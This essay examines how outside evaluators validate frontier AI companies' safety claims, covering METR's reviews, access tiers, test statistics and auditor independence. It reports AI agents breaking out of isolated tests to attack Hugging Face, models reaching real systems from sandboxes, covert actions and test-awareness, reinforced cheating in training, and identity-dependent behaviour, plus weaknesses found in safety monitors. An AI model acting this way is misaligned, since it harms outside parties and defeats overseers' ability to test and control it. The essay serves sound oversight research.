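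A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, whereas good evidence about a model's goals or safeguards might carry over to the next model. METR thought this evidence was largely missing. A company that quoted only METR's agreement would be accurate, but it would omit this gap, which matters most for its next model.

METR agreed that the risk was low because of its own judgement of what the models could do. Its agreement is therefore some evidence that the risk was low, but it hardly supports Anthropic's report, just as a mathematician's other reasons for believing a theorem don't repair a proof with a false step. If Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same reassuring report even if the risk had been high, the report is weak evidence that the risk was low.

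Outsiders can't check METR's best guess either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Until the methods improve, an evaluator's agreement is an informed opinion, which is still worth having, especially when the evaluator explains which parts of the argument it relied on.

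### The review of automated research

METR's next review, in November, covered the same report's section on the risk that AI systems speed up AI research so much that people can't keep it safe. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning" threshold for this risk.

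METR and Anthropic agreed on the forecast, which nobody can verify. METR's doubts were about whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research beyond a certain point, which someone with good enough records could in principle determine.

This time METR had far better access. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there, as measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing evidence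 was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

In October METR worked from a single document, and the public could read its whole review. METR knew far more in November, but the public could see less of the evidence behind its verdict. Better access for evaluators doesn't always give readers a better-supported conclusion, because the most informative evidence about a company is often what the company most wants to keep secret.

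### Investigating an incident, and what it costs

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on a hacking test, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, which the Forum would call confirmation. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to form their own view of how the agents had behaved.

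OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. The narrow scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and related earlier incidents during training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the visit was originally planned for two days. In their first draft, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second, they said the records were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and provided a fuller set. The final report is much better because OpenAI responded to the drafts with more time and data.

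Three people spent six days on site. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' work, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free API credits for running the models. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need researchers to rerun the models in similar situations to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. Ideally, they would also test what happens when part of the training data is removed. The six-day visit could establish much of what the agents did, but finding out why training produced agents that behaved this way would take much more work.

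Preparing evidence for an outside evaluator can reveal problems before the evaluator reads any of it. In 2026, Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. As with the checklist a year earlier, preparing evidence for an outsider led the company to examine its own records more carefully.

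METR has also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, working with Redwood on OpenAI's, and found weaknesses in both. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Checking fixes is an obvious last step for an engagement, but it's easy to leave out because by then the contract has ended and the report is public.

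These projects are small for the size of the companies involved:

| Engagement | Outside staff | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | A small team | About 10 weeks |
| Stress test of monitoring at Anthropic, 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks |
| Stress test of monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks |
| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | 3 | 6 days on site |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, 2026 | 4 | 11 weeks |

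Longer arrangements are now replacing some of these visits. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, which puts METR in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Reuters reports that SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Dividing a report among specialists makes sense, since few organisations can judge both a virology test and an argument about hidden goals, but somebody still has to check whether the chapters together support the report's conclusions.

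### Government testing before release

Government institutes mostly do what the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness work. A developer gives the institute access to a new model shortly before launch, usually by voluntary agreement. The institute runs its own tests, typically of the model's abilities in hacking, biology and autonomous work, and may also try to get past the safeguards. It then sends the results to the developer, which can act on them before release. Unlike non-profits, government institutes can also test in classified areas, where the Forum says outside testing is particularly helpful because a developer may not have the necessary data.

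The institutes vary in what they publish. In December 2024 the British and American institutes released a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The report included scores; for example, the American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model they tried. The British institute has also published a report on an incident during its own security testing of Claude Mythos 5.

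Neither kind of publication amounts to approval. When Britain set up its institute, the government said that the goal was not to designate any system as "safe". The tests concern the model and leave open most questions about the company's own practice. METR and the institutes do some of each other's work. METR is working with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. When a developer says that a government tested its model before release, this usually means that the institute ran some of its own tests and told the company what it found. The public may see only part of the results.

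## How much access and testing does a validator need?

The access a validator needs depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot refuses a particular request, but they would need more access to find out whether the company skipped a safety review last month. The table lists invented claims and the access a validator would need to check each one properly. It starts with the product, then covers the model and the company behind it.

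| Access | Claim that requires it |
|---|---|
| Public product | "The chatbot we released refuses to help with weapons." |
| Model without safeguards | "Even somebody who got past our filters would learn little of use." |
| The model's written reasoning | "If the model planned something harmful, our monitors would see it in the reasoning." |
| Internals and fine-tuning | "Safety training removed this ability and didn't just hide it." |
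| Training records | "No earlier version had hidden goals, and we didn't train the signs away." |
| Governance documents | "We delay a release whenever a test result crosses our limit." |
| Staff interviews | "People follow that rule even when a launch is late." |

Even a validator with every other kind of access should test the public product, because that is what customers get. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's filters can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests can rule out a large test. They recommend also giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. That version shows roughly what a thief or a skilled attacker could get.

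Reading a model's reasoning helps a validator tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing or holding back. Being able to edit the reasoning helps even more. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, which took covert actions in 13.2% of tests. When the researchers deleted the passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, the rate rose to 24.2%.

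Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. Anthropic found signs of recognition in the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview 0.8% of the time, and in its internal activity 6.5% of the time. The tools for reading internal activity make mistakes, so the second figure is less reliable than it looks, but an evaluator who had only the written reasoning would probably have missed most cases. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen examples, lets an evaluator test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability. If a few examples bring the ability back, the safety training had only hidden it.

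Apollo Research also argues for access to training records, because a bad tendency can appear halfway through training and no longer be visible by the end. The records would also show whether the developer repeatedly responded to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, which can add up to the kind of pressure METR asked Anthropic about. There is some evidence that the middle of training matters. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident and found rising rates of complex cheating, which training had then reinforced.

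### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or report one that the model doesn't have (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues expect more access to reduce both errors. Fine-tuning and access to internals mostly reduce false negatives, because they give evaluators more ways to draw out an ability. False positives depend more on time and context. If a model writes a convincing recipe for a toxin and the evaluator has to report tomorrow, the cautious choice is to report a danger. With two more weeks, a chemist could check the recipe and might find that it doesn't work.

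The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the evaluators may get sound results for a version that is never released.

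Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, but one kind of access often can't replace another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. If the trigger is an eight-digit number, 30,000 random guesses have a 0.03% chance of hitting it. A complete set of company documents won't help either if the company doesn't know the backdoor exists.

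### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who finds a way past the safeguards holds information that criminals would like to steal. Even modest access can reveal trade secrets, since outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

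Most of the remedies Charnock and colleagues suggest are common in other industries: confidentiality contracts, temporary accounts, file access logs, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators can also study a model's internals through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already safely offer fine-tuning, word probabilities and details of the safeguards.

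Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them may train its next model on them and so raise its score. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats protecting both sides as a single problem. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried out a technical solution, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). They put Google's model and the evaluators' questions into a sealed computing environment, where neither side could see what the other had put in. AVERI ran one set of unreleased questions and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public stand-ins, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,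 frontier-class AI model*.

The small pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that fits on one chip, and nobody published a safety score. MINT Research reports that the evaluators could not inspect all of the code and that Google's own services were used to verify the sealed environment, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption is thought to add less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into contracts and code review. The method is promising for keeping test questions secret but much less useful for checking claims about training or company practice.

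### Thirty thousand clean trials

Access determines what a validator can test, and there is also the matter of how many tests are enough. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous help in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. A validator sends n such requests and gets no dangerous help at all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the validator can reject any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline case is

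(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Supporting "under 1 in 10,000" therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A spotless result on 300 requests supports only "under 1 in 100". (The 3,000 years without a disaster, in the earlier example about yearly risk, come from the same formula.)

A model can fail this test even if its true failure rate is lower than claimed. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, the model has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. A validator can instead plan a test that allows one failure, but that test needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

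Thirty thousand short questions are cheap to run, but thirty thousand long tasks for an AI agent would cost $300,000 at a hypothetical $10 each. Access to a model's internals can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text before it picks one, so an evaluator who can see these probabilities may be able to read off a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad answer without waiting for one to occur. This works best when the first word or two determines the outcome, as with "Sure" or "Sorry". A long answer can go wrong in too many ways for an evaluator to add up all their probabilities.

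The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific test settings. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does, only the other 3,000 trials show how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

It is also easy to end up with trials that aren't independent. A validator might write 300 requests and have software reword each one 100 times. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the 30,000 tests count as only 300 independent trials, and the result supports a failure rate of "under 1 in 100". In practice, results for the different versions will usually be partly correlated, so the validator should say how many distinct situations the test covered.

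A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 describes requests drawn at random, but attackers choose their requests and adapt them. If each wording has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, someone who tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then publish it. The failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%. This is why red-teamers can learn more from a few hundred clever attempts than from 30,000 random ones, although their results don't convert neatly into an overall failure rate.

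### Models that respond to who is asking

The tester's identity can also affect the result. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) details the Transluce experiment in which only the apparent user changed. The experiment used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Most of the work used Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address.

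Compared with ordinary Americans, the well-known AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also marked answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average effects are small, but some individuals had larger ones. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered its confidence about its own actions by 5.0 points. Picking the most extreme of 280 people tends to exaggerate an effect, but hers was far outside the ordinary range. Her name also lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from several companies, significantly so in 16.

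On borderline harmful requests, outright refusals were about equally common for well-known AI people and for everyone else, but Claude's suspicion and helpfulness varied with the name. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's requests as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. For Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to help. Tests by safety researchers therefore don't always make the safeguards look too good, and a validator can't correct for the bias because its direction depends on the name.

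A shift of one or two points hardly matters for a claim like "under 20%". But a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01 of a percentage point, so a shift a hundred times smaller than these averages could make the claim false. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure failures that rare, so nobody knows whether identity affects them.

Reading a model's reasoning no longer reliably reveals whether the user's identity affected its behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning, and the latest Claude and GPT models in under 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63%. Testers should run at least part of every test through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and repeat it under several identities to see whether the results change. They should also remove their own names from the files an agent can read. This matters for real evaluators, since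 the identity of Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the METR report on the Hugging Face incident, produced one of the two largest overall shifts in the experiment.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would go further and sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary use doesn't let people anticipate new problems. A validator probably needs both invented scenarios, to test for dangers that haven't occurred yet, and samples of real use, to check whether the scenarios were realistic.

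### How soon the findings go stale

The 30,000 trials apply to one version of the model with one set of filters, tools and instructions. Brundage and colleagues call changes to the setup around an unchanged model "configuration drift". A developer might loosen a filter, connect the model to email, or send some customers' requests to a different model at busy times. Any of these changes can alter the risk, even if the product's name stays the same.

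One proposal is to match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Annual or half-yearly reviews may be enough for governance and safety culture. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring should cover settings that can change at any time. Tests made of short questions are well suited to automated monitoring because software can repeat them after every update. Reviews that depend on human judgement go out of date faster than people can redo them. For example, METR's verdict on automated research, published in November, covered the models that Anthropic had in mid-July.

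### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels combine access, time and trust into one scale. The most useful way to compare the levels is by what auditors still have to assume at each one.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors assume | Typical conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new cyberattacks |
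| AAL-2 | Months; some access to internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, interviews across departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The company's own ability tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
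| AAL-4 | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company obeyed agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1 because even good evaluators then examined a single system for a few weeks and relied on the company's word for most of what they couldn't see. Such an audit can catch obvious failures, but not an undisclosed training run or a written policy that nobody follows. AAL-2 can catch carelessness and selective reporting, though probably not a determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels might cost several million dollars a year.

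Some arrangements have since moved past AAL-1. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic had several features of AAL-2. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that six people from Apollo Research will get relevant code and data and records of training runs, and will be able to question unfinished versions of models. This access is deeper than AAL-2 in places, but it covers only agreed claims, models and periods, whereas auditors at AAL-3 would decide where to look. Apollo may also speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

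AAL-3 isn't yet feasible, partly because companies haven't agreed to it and partly because the tools don't exist. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is technically hard to do well. They would also need monitoring that runs for years and exposes no trade secrets. AAL-4 also assumes that the company is trying to cheat, so auditors would have to check the chips for tampering and couldn't rely on any record the company could have altered. In the Google pilot, the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code, even with a willing company and only one small model on one chip. Brundage and colleagues guessed that, if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, which now looks optimistic.

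### Is access evidence?

Apollo Research makes the strongest case for deep access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from internal use and weak company procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the incident supports its argument.

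Access alone does not validate a safety claim, an objection Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A validator can work on site with the model's weights and still learn nothing that bears on the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* asks what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. For example, an evaluator might examine a model's internals with a tool for detecting deception and find none. If nobody has shown that the tool works on models of this kind, the finding is worth very little, however much access the evaluator had.

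Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done either way. Auditors mainly need people who can explain which documents matter. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic fits this view, since its most useful discovery came from asking the company's staff a question. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which few validators could afford.

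Sometimes very little access is enough. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's public argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. They found substantive new problems that affected how much the argument covered. A careful reader can see a gap in reasoning, and one dangerous answer is enough to refute a claim that a model never gives any.

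Refuting a safety claim takes much less access than supporting one. A validator who finds a serious flaw from outside can publish it with some confidence, but one who finds nothing has to show that the access was good enough to reveal a flaw if there was one. So it makes sense for validators to work out what would be different if the claim were false, then negotiate for the access needed to detect that difference. As a useful minimum, Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff relied on to reach their conclusion, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

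## Does it matter who chooses and pays the validator?

Nobody has run an experiment on this question with AI companies, but four economists ran one with polluting factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator can fine the factory or cut off its electricity.

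The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the audit reports were unreliable, despite safeguards that were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

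Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for two years. They took all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
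- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules. For soot and dust, the auditors there had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%,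 to roughly 5% of readings.

The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. That fits the incentives, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The size of the effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants, since it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

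Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### What the experiment can't separate

The Gujarat experiment can't show that payment by the audited company corrupts audits, because every factory in the new system got all the changes together and the sample was too small to test them one at a time. The payment itself also changed in two ways, since the money came from a different source and there was almost twice as much of it.

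Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some hints about the separate parts of the new rules. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after the engineers had recently checked their work at one of them. Both comparisons suggest that checking the auditors matters a lot, whoever pays them.

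### When a rating agency started charging borrowers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other industries. A study of American finance found similar results, but it is weaker evidence. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

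Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change, then rose until there was no difference. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was riskier. If S&P had become more lenient in general, its other ratings should have risen too.

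This study has no equivalent of the engineers' repeat measurements, so it doesn't show which ratings were closer to the truth. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information. That information might justify raising some ratings, especially for risky bonds, where it is likely to matter most. It less easily explains why ratings also rose where the fees were higher.

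### A client who can replace a strict checker

In both cases, the checker's income depended on somebody who wanted a good result and could hire another checker. This can create a strong incentive to lie. Suppose an audit firm has 15 clients, makes a profit of $1,000 a year from each, and expects to keep each for ten years. If honestly reporting a bad result gives it a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs it $5,000 on average. If it is caught lying, it could lose its whole business, worth $150,000. Lying is therefore more profitable than honesty whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in 30.

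With random assignment, an auditor no longer loses $5,000 by reporting honestly, and repeat measurements make a dishonest auditor more likely to be caught. Each reform is weaker alone. An auditor whom the client can't dismiss may still take a bribe or skip the work if nobody checks it, and an auditor who is checked only occasionally still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

When developers choose and pay their validators, reports can become more lenient even if every validator is honest. Suppose ten honest validators use different methods, and some of the methods rarely find anything. If developers prefer the validators who find less, those validators will get more work and the strict ones will shrink, so the average report will become more lenient.

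An AI developer can punish a validator it doesn't pay, because it also controls access to its models. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on good relations with developers to see future models, which may put implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could endanger that access. Refusing all payment therefore removes only one of the two ways a developer could punish a validator. The Gujarat reform took away the factory's control over both the auditor's fee and the choice of auditor.

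### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues think that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit are at significant risk of "rubber stamping", and that the bias can be unconscious. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well any of them work. They do recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

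| Who pays | Example | Who could punish a strict validator |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The advisers OpenAI hired after the Hugging Face incident | The developer, by hiring somebody else next time |
| Philanthropists | METR | The donors, and the developer if it controls access |
| A levy or pool | The new system in Gujarat | Whoever runs the pool |
| Insurers | A proposal | The insurer, although it has reasons to want accuracy |
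| The state | The British and American institutes | Politicians, and the developer if testing is voluntary |

Insurers have a reason to validate carefully because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit or at bankruptcy. A company that has insured a developer for $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether the worst case would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion, and the worst cases are the ones people most want validators to examine. Insurers may be better judges of frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

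A levy would come closest to the Gujarat design, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for many more audits. Deciding who should run it is harder. If the developers' own industry body chose the validators, the companies could still act together to avoid strict ones. Licensing validators wouldn't prevent this either if each developer could choose from the list. Random assignment would, but it needs enough interchangeable validators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms measuring the same pollutants with the same equipment, whereas only a few organisations can examine a frontier model for hidden goals, and they don't agree on the method.

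### Refusing the developers' money

Philanthropy pays for much of today's outside evaluation. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, the British AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which is less than one ten-thousandth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation that May.

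METR accepts free use of the companies' models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that this is a form of payment, since model access is the main thing these companies sell. Some free access is hard to avoid, because evaluators have to run a model to test it, and charging them full price would only reduce the number of tests. But METR also uses the access for its own research and engineering, and that part is a subsidy. The subsidy probably gives the companies fairly little influence over METR, which has $71 million in new commitments. The free credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth well under 1% of that sum. Losing similar support would be much harder for a small evaluator.

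Donors also have their own interests. Gyges traces some of METR's money back towards Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie, but METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everybody involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

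A widely shared post by another writer, Kevin Bass, went further and called for Congress to investigate. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the claim without checking it. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and the investor at the centre of the claim, says his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

That answers a charge of personal greed, but a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. This may not affect METR much, since the money passes through at least one other organisation, METR has many other donors, and nobody has produced a case where a donor influenced a finding. The connection is much more remote than the one in Gujarat, where the factory paid the auditor directly and could hire a different one the next year. Readers should still know about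 it before they decide how much to trust a report, and they shouldn't have to learn it from a newsletter.

### FrontierMath and the cost of a secret funder

A mathematics benchmark became the subject of a dispute because readers didn't know who had paid for it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems that it kept mostly unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement.

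In January 2025 it emerged that some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known this either. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see, to check the results.

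The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the public model was a different version and Epoch used an updated set of problems. There is also no evidence that the funding made the problems easier. But a benchmark that looked independent turned out to belong to a company whose model it measured, so people who had trusted the 25% score had to reconsider it. OpenAI's access to the solutions was arguably a bigger problem than its funding, and readers couldn't take either into account while they were secret.

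Epoch AI now says on its website that it created the benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. It also says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but that it receives money from large AI companies such as Google.

### Friends, spouses and office neighbours

Gyges's most serious objection to METR concerns its staff's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit somebody they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to be a check on a company with thousands.

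Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar doubts among White House officials and AI executives, some of whom see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing is relevant but doesn't fully settle the question, because under accountants' rules it would also matter whether anyone was discussing the appointment during the investigation.

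Critics also complain that evaluators are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Someone worried about this connection would expect evaluators to exaggerate the danger, whereas Gyges expects them to go easy on their friends. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could be too pessimistic about AI in general and too trusting of the company where their friends work. Such an evaluator would tend to recommend that other companies slow down first.

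METR's published verdicts don't look especially lenient, and its October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment was harsh. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, and nobody can say whether a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would have agreed. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the auditors' bias by comparing their reports with the true level of pollution. Nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model in that way, so neither METR nor its critics can show how biased METR is.

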